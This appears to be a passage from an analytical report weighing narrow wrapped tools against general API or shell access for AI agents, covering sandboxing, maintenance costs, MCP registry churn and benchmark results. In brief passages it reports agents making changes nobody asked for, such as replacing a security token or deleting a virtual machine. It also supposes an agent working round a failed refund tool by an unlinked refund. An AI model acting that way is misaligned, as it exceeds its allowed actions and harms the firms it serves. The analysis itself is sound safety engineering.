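| Windows, access control lists | 22,350 | Most lines forward legitimate requests that the sandbox would block |
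| Linux, seccomp | 11,301 | Includes a layer that handles blocked system calls |
| Linux, chroot | 605 | Restricts files but leaves the network open |
| Mac OS X, Seatbelt | 560 | Still grants broad rights |
| Linux, SELinux | 200 | Broad rights, because fine-grained policies are hard to write |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 | Relies on Chromium's existing division into processes |

The largest count is more than 200 times the smallest for roughly the same purpose. The table favours Capsicum somewhat, since Watson and colleagues designed Capsicum and the 100 lines don't include their changes to the operating system. The chroot and SELinux versions, which were also short, provided weaker protection. Even so, the pattern applies to agents. If Square could issue a key that permitted only refunds of up to 100 dollars to the original card, the shop would have much less to build.

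### Days per library in Firefox

The best measurement of how long wrappers take to build comes from the browser Firefox, which relies on dozens of outside libraries for tasks such as displaying images and playing video. An error in one of them could let an attacker take over the page with a malicious image. In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) put such libraries in sandboxes and treated all their output as untrusted. To do this they built RLBox, a framework that makes the compiler report an error wherever Firefox uses a library's output without checking it.

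With RLBox, sandboxing a library in Firefox took a bit over two days on average and added roughly 180 lines of code. The time average covers four libraries, which took one to three days each. The researchers had no day counts for two image libraries because they converted those while still writing RLBox. Outside Firefox, sandboxing a module for the Apache web server took one person-day, and a password library for Node.js took about two hours.

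For agents, how those days were divided matters more than the total. RLBox generated 607 lines of connecting code and handled nearly 300 places where the two sides exchanged memory addresses. It also found 100 places where Firefox needed to check a value, but people had to write the 35 checks themselves, each only a few lines long. Narayan and colleagues call this the hardest part of the job, because the programmer has to understand what the values mean. In one case, a library passes Firefox the number of the image row it has reached, and Firefox uses that number to decide where in memory to write. To write a safe check, the programmer first has to work out that the result must leave room for one more row.

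`refund_order` has the same proportions, since its cap is a single comparison that someone first has to decide on.

Two days is also close to the 3 days per tool assumed in the shop's budget, but the match is only weak support for that assumption. The people doing the work had designed the framework, so two days is optimistic for anyone else, and it excludes the time they spent building the framework. Putting RLBox into the public version of Firefox was slower too. After six months, Narayan and colleagues had rewritten the framework, replaced the sandboxing method and released one sandboxed library, with others in progress. However, a library contains many functions and needed about six checks on average, so it is bigger than most single tools.

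### Google's proxies for administrators

Google's engineers run the company's servers with many command-line programs, and a mistyped argument in some of them can shut down a live service. Google wanted to restrict what engineers could do with these programs, but *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) explains that tracking every program, adding central logging and protecting its dangerous actions would have been "difficult and expensive". The company instead built one shared program, the Tool Proxy, and blocked direct connections to the servers except in emergencies.

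An engineer puts a short prefix in front of the usual command, which sends it to the proxy. The proxy logs the request, checks it against a written policy and, if the policy requires approval, waits for a second person to approve it. It then runs the command and returns the result. The book's sample policy lets administrators run the program that controls Borg, Google's system for assigning work to servers, once someone from a group of senior administrators has approved the command. This policy entry is a few lines long and includes its own test.

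The sample policy allows any arguments, so it is much broader than `refund_order`. The approver does what the cap and the ownership check do in the shop's tool. Google avoided the labour of writing a wrapper for each program partly by having people spend time reviewing each risky command.

Google lists the proxy's drawbacks as maintenance, mistakes in the policies, the risk that everyone depends on one system, and resistance from engineers who would rather connect directly. The proxy is part of Zero Touch Prod, a wider programme that aims to stop people from changing live systems directly. According to another chapter of the book, that approach requires extensive automation, new safe APIs and reliable approval systems. A firm that looked only at the short policy entries would badly underestimate the work.

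Google estimates that the programme could have prevented or softened about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), Google's staff set criteria for which outages counted, applied them to a sample of incident reports and extrapolated to the rest. Czapiński and Wolafka report that the estimated savings were "significantly higher" than the cost of adoption, but they publish neither amount. The 13% is Google's assessment of its own programme and does not represent an observed fall in outages.

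Google's scale helps explain why the investment was worthwhile. Czapiński and Wolafka assume that each service has 14 engineers and that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is then under 1.4% for a single service, but over 75% for 100 services with 1,400 engineers. One proxy can protect all 100 services, so its cost per service falls as the company grows. A small company with one agent has to bear the full cost of building a proxy or buy one from someone else.

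Even with its resources, Google builds narrow interfaces only where the work is predictable enough. *How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) describes how the company replaced shell access for most of its teams. Teams that ran a limited set of known commands got narrow APIs with a few methods each, which Google prefers because they are the safest and the easiest to audit. Teams that couldn't predict their commands got a proxy that authorises each one. A few teams working on the lowest levels of the infrastructure kept the shell, with a colleague's approval, because their hardest problems didn't suit a proxy.

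### Where the comparison with agents fails

OpenSSH and Firefox were finished programs. Their developers could read the code, list every request that one part would make of another, and block all other requests without users losing anything. Provos and colleagues explicitly aimed for this. Developers can't write such a list for a support agent, because customers ask for things that nobody at the shop predicted. The lines of code and days of work measured in these projects therefore leave out the cost of lost tasks, which was the largest item in the shop's budget.

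The order of requests is also harder to enforce. Before a user has logged in, the OpenSSH monitor accepts requests only in the sequence the login procedure requires, and it shuts down if it receives one out of sequence. By contrast, a conversation about a missing parcel can start with the refund, turn to a change of address and come back to the refund. A tool could require some order, such as a lookup before any payment, but a strict sequence would block legitimate requests.

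Checks on an agent's actions are also less conclusive. Firefox can establish for certain whether a number fits inside a block of memory, but a refund can pass every check and still be a mistake. An attacker who deceives a support agent can still get it to pay out money, whereas Narayan and colleagues note that one who takes over a sandboxed image decoder can at worst change how images look.

Wrappers for agents are in some respects easier to build. Much of the work on Firefox concerned memory addresses and other details of C and C++, which don't arise in a wrapper around a web API. But RLBox could use the compiler to find all 100 places that needed a check. No comparable program can detect that the shop has forgotten to forbid `unlinked` refunds, so the person who reviews the tool has to notice the missing rule. Arcade also rewrote its descriptions repeatedly, which the older projects didn't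 have to do because ordinary programs don't choose functions by reading about them.

Google's administrators resemble agents more closely, because their work varies and they type commands. But they are employees who can explain a request to a colleague, and they make few risky requests in a day. At 50,000 tasks a year, the shop's agent handles about 137 a day. If one in ten needed approval and each approval took two minutes, someone would spend nearly half an hour a day approving them. At 500,000 tasks a year, it would take more than four and a half hours a day. Google also lets engineers bypass the proxy in an emergency, which is a bad fit for an agent that reads messages from strangers, because an attacker would only need to convince the agent that there was an emergency.

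## The labour of keeping wrappers working

`refund_order` can stop working, or start doing the wrong thing, without anyone at the shop changing it. Square may change its refund endpoint, or MCP may change how agents and servers exchange messages. The shop may switch to a language model that responds differently to the tool's description. Customers may start asking for things the tool can't do, such as a refund split between a card and store credit.

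### Why working tools need changes

A wrapped service can change substantially between versions. In *DeltaMCP*, Pujara, Zhu and Chen (2026) found that two versions of the same specification for a Microsoft Azure cloud service could differ by more than 500,000 tokens, partly because the researchers had first copied every shared definition into each place that used it. Most of a change that large is irrelevant to any one tool, but somebody has to find the relevant part. Regenerating the whole server from the new specification avoids this search, but it overwrites any safeguards and logging that developers added by hand (Pujara et al., 2026), and those additions provide most of a narrow tool's value.

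How a change to Square's API affects the shop depends on how the shop wrote its tool. If Square added another argument as risky as `unlinked`, a wrapper that copies the specification would offer it to the agent at the next update. `refund_order` wouldn't, because its code fills in a fixed set of fields, but it would still be vulnerable if Square changed how it handles missing fields.

Switching to a new model can cause problems because a tool description that suited one model may mislead another. The team maintaining the tools doesn't fully control when it switches, since providers retire old models. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Hyungjin Lukas Kim's study of open-source applications. In that study, most of the observed moves away from retired models came after the retirement date, when requests to the old models were already failing.

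New tasks create work even when nothing has broken. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes a complaint that the payment company Stripe's toolkit had no tools for handling payment disputes, which were "not available on MCP". The paper classes this as a fault in how the server declares its tools, but for the user it was a job that the toolset didn't cover.

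### How often published servers change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a census of the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, in August 2026. Of its 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Between consecutive versions, 51.1% of those 8,900 had changed their advertised description, downloadable packages or hosted web address. At least one change was silent for 40.6%, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. The web addresses of 370 servers moved to a different host, and MCP doesn't notify software that already uses a server when this happens. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

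Many of the silent changes are probably trivial. Rewriting a server's description, which the registry limits to 100 characters, counts as a silent change, and 36.4% of the 8,900 servers had done so. The percentages also exclude servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers had changed something they advertise.

The census can't track tool definitions, which matter most to a firm that uses these servers, because none of the registry's 72,606 version records lists a server's tools or their arguments. If a vendor raised the limit in its refund tool from 100 dollars to 10,000, the census would show no change.

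Changes are also concentrated in a few servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days, to the end of July 2026. Among servers with enough observations, three quarters never changed their entry, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. About 11.9% of servers changed within 30 days. Compounding the average daily rate would predict 35.8%, about three times the actual share, because the same servers change repeatedly. A firm that relies on ten typical outside servers can therefore expect about one of them to change its entry in a given month.

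Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash (a short code computed from the text) changes, and periodically checking the whole registry. A firm could do the same with the tool lists its vendors' servers return. Comparing hashes is easy to automate, so people only need to look at tools whose definitions have changed.

### How updates affect agents

*MCPEvol-Bench* studied changes in the tools themselves and also tested hosted servers every week for three months. The share of servers that responded properly fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The paper attributes the decline mainly to compatibility conflicts after updates, but its evidence is the type of error each server returned, and those errors can have other causes.

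To measure the effect on agents, the researchers had a language model edit 123 working servers with 1,272 tools. Each round applied one kind of change that real developers make, such as adding a tool, adding an argument or rewriting a description. The model had to preserve the tools' original functions, and automated tests checked the result. Agents then attempted 201 tasks using the original servers, versions edited three times and versions edited five times. Another language model scored how well they completed each task, from 1 to 10.

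| Model | Original tools | After five edits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | -13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | -14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | -5.3% |

All three models now have successors. Opus's score fell much less than the other two models' scores, despite starting at almost the same level, so a firm can't use a model's success with today's tools to predict how well it will handle updated ones.

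Scores dropped by 0.96 points when a tool was added, by 0.81 when a tool's description was rewritten, and by only 0.13 when a tool was removed. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted the name or code of a departure station, and the agent found all the trains between the two cities with one call. The edited description added that another tool could supply station codes. Although the original call still worked, the agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between only one pair of stations and missed the rest. Its score fell from 10 to 5.

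The experiment may exaggerate the harm that real updates do, because the researchers selected tasks that agents could solve with the original tools, which gave those tools an advantage. They also ran 86 tasks on current and older versions of 50 real servers. Agents did worse on the older versions, where GPT-5.4 scored 6.63, compared with 7.56 on the current ones. This result is at least as consistent with developers improving their tools over time as with the researchers' interpretation that their simulated problems occur in practice. For maintenance, the safer conclusion is that even an edit to a description can change how an agent behaves, so someone should rerun the agent's test tasks afterwards.

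### The same call with a different effect

An update can also change what a call does. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's official MCP server. If an agent calls the `create_repository` tool without the optional `private` argument, version 1.3 of the server creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. Kim and Kang confirmed this by running both versions and capturing the requests meant for GitHub.

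The upgrade to 1.4 makes the tool safer, but going back to 1.3 can expose code:

1. The agent reads the tool definition from version 1.4, under which leaving out `private` creates a private repository. It wants a private one, so it writes a call containing only the name.
2. The call waits for a person to approve it.
3. Meanwhile, the operator goes back to version 1.3 because of some unrelated problem.
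4. The approved call reaches version 1.3, which accepts it as valid and creates a public repository.

Kim and Kang reproduced this sequence on Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines. After the operator's rollback, every waiting call was a request for a public repository, though neither the agent nor the approver had made a mistake.

A schema test wouldn't catch the problem, because it checks that the call has a name and that the name is text, which is true for both versions. An effect test sends the call, captures the request the wrapper produces and checks that it specifies a private repository. For `refund_order`, an effect test might check that a 30-dollar refund produces exactly one request, for 30 dollars, against the original payment, with no `unlinked` argument. Someone has to write such tests for each tool and rerun them whenever the wrapper or one of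 its libraries changes. Capturing requests can't reveal a change on Square's side, so the shop would also need to run some tests against a practice account.

Comparing tool definitions before and after an update catches some changes in behaviour but not all. Kim and Kang tested two releases of a server for the version-control program Git that had the same relevant definition. The older release could treat an argument as a command option and create a file, while the newer one rejected the call. Similarly, an older release of DBHub, a database server, changed data even in read-only mode, and a later one refused to. Both updates were fixes, but an update that introduced such a fault could be just as hard to detect from the definition.

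A narrow tool can always set fields such as `private` in its own code, so that their values don't depend on the agent or the service's default. This precaution takes very little labour. Both versions of GitHub's server created a private repository when the call included `private: true`.

Kim and Kang also tried to automate part of the checking. For each of four tools, they wrote a profile with instructions for finding the relevant code in a release and working out what a call will do. The profiles handled 29 of 32 official releases without edits. The other three needed human review because DBHub's developers had reorganised their code. This suggests that checking a release can take little work once a profile exists. But Kim and Kang chose releases around known changes in behaviour, so 3 in 32 isn't a typical rate. They also don't report how long the profiles took to write.

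### The protocol revision of July 2026

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 gave every server a reason to change at the same time, which makes it a useful case for studying migration. Jaiswal (2026) called it the biggest update since the protocol's launch. The revision removed the handshake that used to begin a connection, along with protocol-level sessions, which servers could use to link one call to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A developer who relied on sessions now has to issue reference codes instead, add arguments to tools so that the agent can return the codes, and check who is using each one.

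Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 hosted servers from the official registry and contacted each one on 24 October and again on 24 November. They sent one request in the new style and one in the old, without logging in.

| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both protocols | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
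| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Among servers whose protocol the researchers could observe, the share supporting only the old protocol fell from 79.7% to 72.9%. Of the 422 old-only servers observed on both dates, 27 had added the new protocol and none had dropped the old one. Another 62 old-only servers became unreachable, more than had added the new protocol, though 46 of those were on a single host with a connection failure.

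Even 27 upgrades may be too high a count, because 17 of these servers had rejected the new-style request in October for lacking a login and may already have supported the new protocol. Leaving out all servers that responded this way gives 10 upgrades among 386, or 2.6% in a month instead of 6.4%. If the monthly rate stayed constant, which two observations a month apart can't establish, half of the old-only servers would have upgraded after about ten months at the higher rate, or more than two years at the lower one.

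These counts are also weak evidence of how much labour migration takes. Sixteen of the 27 upgraded servers were under one domain, so a single operator may have done the work once for all of them. Developers could also put off migrating, so the slow uptake doesn't show that migration is difficult. The Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that servers built with the new TypeScript library keep using the old protocol until a developer switches the new one on. The older Python library still receives critical bug fixes and security patches, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide*. The agent's side can adapt too, using an automatic mode that tries the new protocol and falls back to the old one, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

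Putting off upgrades seems to be common. In November, 523 servers in the sample answered the old handshake, and 185 of them reported a version older than the one from November 2025. Seventeen still reported the original version from 2024.

The only account of the effort itself comes from a practitioner's blog, MCP Playground Online (2026), and is weak evidence. It says that the code changes are small and that libraries handle most of them. The most common problem it reports is that older agents can't connect to servers that accept only the new protocol, so it recommends that public servers support both the old and new ones.

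Developers who support both the old and new versions have to test both. The Agentic AI Foundation lists extra tests for this, such as whether a new agent can fall back when it connects to an old server. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) similarly recommends keeping old tool definitions available for a while after a breaking change. A vendor with thousands of unknown users has to do this extra work, but the shop can avoid it because it runs both the agent and the server and can upgrade them together.

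### Faults and abandoned servers

Some maintenance is ordinary repair. Owotogbe and colleagues collected bug reports from 473 actively maintained MCP server repositories in September 2025. They studied the 200 repositories with the most fault reports and confirmed 833 runtime faults. Faults in declaring tools, running them or returning their results made up 23.0%. Mismatches between data and its declared format made up 17.6%, and problems with stored state or configuration 17.2%. Some servers reported success when the operation had gone wrong, which is another reason for tests to check what the operation did.

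The same study comes closest to measuring labour. In it, 55 developers reported which faults they had met and whether diagnosing them took low, medium or high effort. Of those who had met mismatches with a declared schema, 60% rated the effort low and 7% high. For missing permission checks, the figures were 24% and 33%. Narrow tools depend heavily on permission checks, so their faults may take longer to diagnose than those of simple wrappers. However, only about 22 developers rated missing permission checks, and "high effort" could mean an afternoon or a fortnight. The study's taxonomy is also partly out of date, because it includes faults in the handshake and sessions, which the July 2026 revision removed.

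Issue counts, like commit counts, don't indicate hours of work, because issues vary too much in size. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) gathered 8,304 closed issues from 279 server repositories, about 30 per repository.

Developers also abandon servers, leaving users to take over the code, find a replacement or do without the tool. Kraishan found that 2,548 of the 17,190 registry entries with a usable GitHub link, or 15%, pointed to a repository that no longer existed or was no longer public. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, reported that 40.9% of 8,060 servers had received an update within 90 days and that 21.9% had been inactive for over a year. The second figure is odd because MCP was less than a year old at the time, but it probably includes older projects later listed as MCP servers.

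### The shop's maintenance budget

These studies show that tools change often enough to need regular attention, and that most of the changes come from a few servers, but none measures how long a person spends on each change. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides data linking 78,302 candidate server projects to records of code changes, reviews and issues. Researchers could use it to measure how long fixes take to arrive, but not the hours of labour involved, because much of that time may be waiting.

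The assumed maintenance budget of 7,200 dollars a year pays for nine days of work on the shop's 12 tools. If the shop changes models twice a year and spends two days each time rerunning test tasks and adjusting descriptions, five days remain for changes at Square and other suppliers, protocol upgrades, repairs and reviews of the shop's own limits. That seems tight but possible in a quiet year. If maintenance took twice as long, the extra yearly cost of narrow tools would rise from 37,133 to 44,333 dollars, and the break-even loss would rise from about 743,000 to 887,000 dollars.

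### The upkeep of general access

An agent with general access faces the same changes, but they create different work.

| Change | Work with narrow tools | Work with general access |
|---|---|---|
| The service changes its API | Update and retest the wrapper | Often none, if the agent can read the new documentation; saved scripts may break |
| MCP changes | Upgrade the server and the agent's side | None for a plain shell |
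| The shop changes models | Retest tool choice and descriptions | Retest a much wider range of behaviour |
| Customers bring new tasks | Build a tool or pass the task to staff | Usually none, unless the task needs new permissions |

General access appears to need less upkeep in most rows, mainly because the agent adapts to changes itself, but this adaptation also carries a risk. If Square started rejecting a certain kind of refund, `refund_order` would fail and staff would hear about it, but an agent with the API key might look for another way to pay the customer and find the `unlinked` refund. General access is also harder to test, because the agent writes its own requests and there is no fixed list to check after an update.

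The sandbox around the agent also needs maintenance. Someone has to install security updates, replace credentials, revise the network rules and read the logs. No published study appears to measure this work, so the shop's figure of 2,000 dollars a year, or two and a half days, is an assumption.

Narrow tools could offset some of their extra maintenance cost by making logs faster to review. If someone checks 1% of the shop's 50,000 tasks and needs five minutes to follow each free-form log, the review takes about 42 hours a year and costs 4,167 dollars at 100 dollars an hour. With the labelled logs of narrow tools, each check might take one minute, which would reduce the yearly cost to 833 dollars. If neither maintenance budget already includes this work, adding it reduces the extra cost of maintaining narrow tools from 5,200 dollars a year to about 1,900.

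## Tasks lost when the toolset is narrow

The shop's budget assumes that an agent with narrow tools cannot do 10% of the tasks it could do with general access, and this loss makes up two thirds of the tools' extra cost. In experiments, the loss has ranged from almost nothing to about 40%, depending mainly on how well the tools fitted the work.

### Three interfaces on 729 business tasks

Bechard and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, using 729 tasks on three business platforms. ServiceNow (330 tasks) handles requests to a company's IT department, GitLab (192) hosts software projects, and ERPNext (207) keeps records of sales, stock and staff. Most tasks were short, such as ordering a laptop, opening an issue or creating an invoice.

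The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The first had the tools of a publicly available MCP server for the platform, the second had a web browser, and the third had a terminal that could send any request to the platform's API. They ran each kind with the same four models. After every task, a program checked the platform's records, or the agent's answer if the task was to find information. The table shows the share of tasks completed and the average model cost per task.

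| Model | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

The agents with ready-made tools completed about half as many tasks as the terminal agents. The gap of 35 to 40 points is too large to be due to chance, since success rates had a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points when the researchers repeated parts of the test. The browser agents did about as well as the terminal agents with three of the four models, but cost two to eight times as much.

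Bechard and colleagues describe the tool agents as consistently the cheapest, but their averages show this only for the two Claude models. Because failed attempts also cost money, the cost of a completed task is the average cost divided by the success rate. With Sonnet, this was $1.55 for the tool agent and $0.77 for the terminal agent. With Opus, the two were nearly equal, at $1.48 and $1.55.

### Missing tools and missing fields

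Most of the gap came from operations that had no tool. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, but none could order equipment from the company's catalogue, which ruled out 90 tasks. It also had no tools for hardware and problem records (60 tasks), dashboard charts (40), opening a particular page (10) or acting as another user (10). Together, these gaps ruled out 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. The ERPNext server couldn't delete records, which ruled out another 10 tasks. Unavailable tools on the GitLab server ruled out 65, some only because its project milestone tools are off by default.

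Bechard and colleagues also compared the agents on the remaining 444 tasks, for which every agent had a suitable interface. The tool agents' success rate rose to between 52% and 60%, while the terminal agents stayed at 73% to 79%. It follows from these percentages that about 70% of the terminal agents' lead came from tasks without a tool and about 30% from tasks where a tool existed. (The terminal agents failed all 10 tasks that required acting as another user, so those don't count as coverage loss compared with a terminal.)

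The tools that existed often left out fields. A tool for reporting an incident might accept a handful of fields when ServiceNow's API accepts dozens, so an agent can't set the rest. This probably explains much of the tool agents' failure on the 50 ServiceNow form-filling tasks. The server had tools for three of the five kinds of form, yet the tool agents completed only 2% of these tasks, averaged over the four models. The terminal agents completed 89%.

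A narrow tool may leave out a field for safety, as `refund_order` does with the destination. The gaps in a public ServiceNow server are probably not safety decisions, because its developers don't know any particular customer's rules. These gaps keep agents from completing some tasks and give customers little protection.

The number of tools was a poor guide to coverage. Agents completed 45% to 49% of tasks on GitLab with 81 tools, but only 12% to 19% on ServiceNow with 83. They did best on ERPNext, at 56% to 69%, with only seven broad tools that can create, read or update almost any type of record.

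### One generic tool

Bechard and colleagues then gave an agent only a generic tool for sending requests to the platform's API, with no shell or files. The agent completed 73.5% of the 729 tasks with Sonnet and 79.2% with Opus. These rates were slightly higher than the terminal agents', at about a quarter of the cost or less.

The loss came from the tools' granularity, meaning how small a part of the service each one covered, and not from tool calling itself. Success roughly doubled when agents switched from ready-made tools to the generic one, which still takes structured calls with named arguments but can make any request the API accepts. Giving agents a terminal, which adds a shell and a place to store files, hardly changed success further. The terminal agents mostly sent web requests anyway, which made up 97.3% of their actions with Sonnet on ServiceNow.

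Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, tested the effect of the protocol more directly by giving six models the same operations as MCP tools and as typed commands. The models worked in simulations of housework, online shopping and science experiments. Commands scored higher in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and simulation, and MCP tools in the other eight. Some differences were large. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, scored 57% on housework with commands and 20% with tools, but on shopping it scored 60% with commands and 64% with tools. A firm can lose tasks because its model handles one format badly, but MCP tools were not consistently worse than commands.

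The generic tool recovered the lost tasks by removing the limits, which is a problem for anyone who wants narrow tools. If the shop used one, its agent could send an `unlinked` refund as easily as an ordinary one. Bechard and colleagues propose restricting the agent's credential instead of its tools. They also expect a terminal to do better than the generic tool on work their test hardly included, such as sorting through very large results, making the same change to dozens of records in one loop, or uploading files.

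### Tools written for the tasks

Bechard and colleagues deliberately used public MCP servers without modifying them. A firm with its own developers would soon notice that its agent couldn't order laptops, and one good ordering tool might recover most of those 90 tasks. The 35-to-40-point loss therefore applies to firms that install a public server and leave it unchanged, and it probably overstates the loss for firms that write their own tools.

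*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compares bash, a widely used shell, with purpose-built tools on 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with shared files, a chat service and AI-played colleagues. The researchers wrote 60 tools to cover the company's services and files. Scores include partial credit.

| Tasks and model | Tools only | Shell only |
|---|---|---|
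| Software company, Opus 4.8 | 44.9%, $1.20 | 69.4%, $0.37 |
| Software company, GPT-5.5 | 45.3%, $0.66 | 67.1%, $0.56 |
| Professional analysis, Opus 4.8 | 41.1%, $0.73 | 48.5%, $0.48 |
| Professional analysis, GPT-5.5 | 39.8%, $0.52 | 44.6%, $0.40 |

On the software company tasks, agents with 60 tools written for those tasks scored more than 20 points below agents with a shell. Adding the 60 tools to the shell didn't help. Narrow tools are poorly suited to a software company because much of its work consists of writing and running programs, which a list of service and file operations can't cover in advance. The professional analysis tasks, from investment banking, consulting and law, mostly involve reading and editing documents. On these, the shell's lead was only 5 to 7 points, even though the agents with narrow tools had just 20 of them.

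Coverage loss may also grow as models improve. Bechard and colleagues repeated their test with two smaller models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B. The terminal agents' success rates were 31 and 23 points lower than with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the tool agents' were only 14 and 5 points lower. With ready-made tools, a weak model doesn't have to find the right address and compose the request. A strong model can do this itself, so the tools' limits hold it back more. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any in these experiments, so they might lose more tasks when restricted to the same tools.

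Commercial interests may have influenced which comparisons researchers ran. Bechard and colleagues work at ServiceNow, which benefits when agents can do more on its platform. Most of Mak's team works at Microsoft, which sells agents that use a shell. These affiliations don't make the measurements wrong, and the ServiceNow team has published its tasks and code so others can check them.

### Changes that nobody asked for

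Agents with more capabilities can also do more damage. The automatic checks in the ServiceNow study confirmed that the requested record existed, but not that everything else was unchanged. Bechard and colleagues therefore examined every request to change data in about 2,900 task attempts by the terminal agents and about as many by the tool agents. They left out the browser agents because the logs don't show whether a click submitted a form or only opened a menu.

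The terminal agents sent such requests on 73% of tasks and the tool agents on 47%. The platforms refused 31% of the terminal agents' requests and 2% of the tool agents'. Most of the extra requests were retries after an error. Retrying can create duplicates, but in 200 attempts at filling in a form, the terminal agents created only two duplicates and the tool agents none. On tasks that only asked for information, the terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 attempts and the tool agents in 2 of 466. One of these tasks only required reading a security token for a news feed, but agents using three of the four models tried to replace the token.

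The difference is in the expected direction, but counts of 9 and 2 are too small to give a reliable ratio. If half of the shop's 50,000 yearly tasks were simple look-ups, these rates would mean about 480 unrequested attempts a year with a terminal and about 110 with ready-made tools. When a tool was missing, agents with ready-made tools sometimes reached their goal in a way that was harder to audit, so they were not always safer.

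None of these mistakes was caused by an attacker. Bechard and colleagues ran no adversarial tests, so their results don't show how well narrow tools limit what an attacker can do through a manipulated agent, which is the main reason to choose them. A fair comparison would give both kinds of agent the same malicious messages and count the resulting losses as well as the completed tasks.

### Tools compared with a browser

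One experiment appears to contradict the others. Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *TheMCPCompany*, tested agents on 175 tasks from the same simulated software company that Mak and colleagues used. Agents with the right tools beat agents with a browser by 13.79 points, averaged over six models, and cost $2.29 (54%) less per task.

The results are compatible because the baselines differ. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues compared tools with a text-based browser, in which the agent has to read whole web pages and work through menus. They didn't include a comparison with an agent that uses only a terminal. Their tool agents also never had narrow access, because they kept a shell and a Python interpreter, which the researchers considered necessary for the tasks. The tools had no gaps that mattered, since the researchers generated most of them from the services' complete APIs, added missing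 ones by hand and checked that every task was possible.

The experiment therefore removed coverage loss in advance and measured the remaining benefit of tools over a browser, which was large. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) similarly reports that most agents that operate a computer through its screen became more accurate when researchers added MCP tools. Moving to tools could help a firm's agents complete more tasks, and do so more safely, if they now click through web pages, but agents that already send requests from a terminal would more likely lose the ability to complete some tasks.

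Complete coverage can require more tool descriptions than any model can take in at once. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues ended up with more than 18,000 tools, almost 17,000 of them for Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, so in a second test the agents had to search for their tools. Their average lead over the browser agent shrank to 5.39 points. GPT-5 lost only 2 points by having to search, but the smaller GPT-5-mini lost 17 and fell slightly below the browser agent.

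The best models completed 9 of 10 simple Azure tasks, such as deleting a given resource, but only 1 of 7 complex ones, such as repairing a broken application. Those models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. During one Azure task, GPT-5 permanently deleted a virtual machine by mistake. A toolset that avoids losing tasks by covering every operation also includes the destructive operations, so it may not limit damage much.

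### The cost of describing tools

The program around a model normally sends the description of every tool with every request, so a long list costs money each time and leaves less room for the task. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that the descriptions of PayPal's more than 2,000 tools took 140,200 tokens, or 70% of what a model with a 200,000-token limit can read at once. Models that run on a laptop have this problem with far fewer tools. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), 98 descriptions took about 23,000 tokens and filled 60% to 73% of such a model's limit in the first request, although agents never called 39 of the tools in scored trials.

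Models also pick the wrong tool more often when the list of tools is long. *HumanMCP* (2026) measured how often small models picked the right tool for a request. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 98.4% of the time with 10 tools to choose from and 88.2% with 100. That model is old, and stronger ones probably lose less accuracy.

Listing the shop's 12 tools adds little overhead. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026), drawing on public audits, puts the tool list for a database server with 10 to 15 tools at about 2,500 tokens. If a support conversation takes ten requests to the model, sending a list that size each time adds 25,000 tokens. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per million tokens, that costs 7.5 cents per conversation, or 3,750 dollars a year for 50,000 conversations. Many providers charge about 90% less for text they have just processed, which would cut the yearly cost to roughly 700 dollars.

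Agents with general access also send tool descriptions to the model. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero et al., 2026) tested seven agent programs on one six-step job in a GitHub project. Even with no MCP server attached, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sent 27 descriptions of its built-in tools and started at around 22,000 tokens before the task added any.

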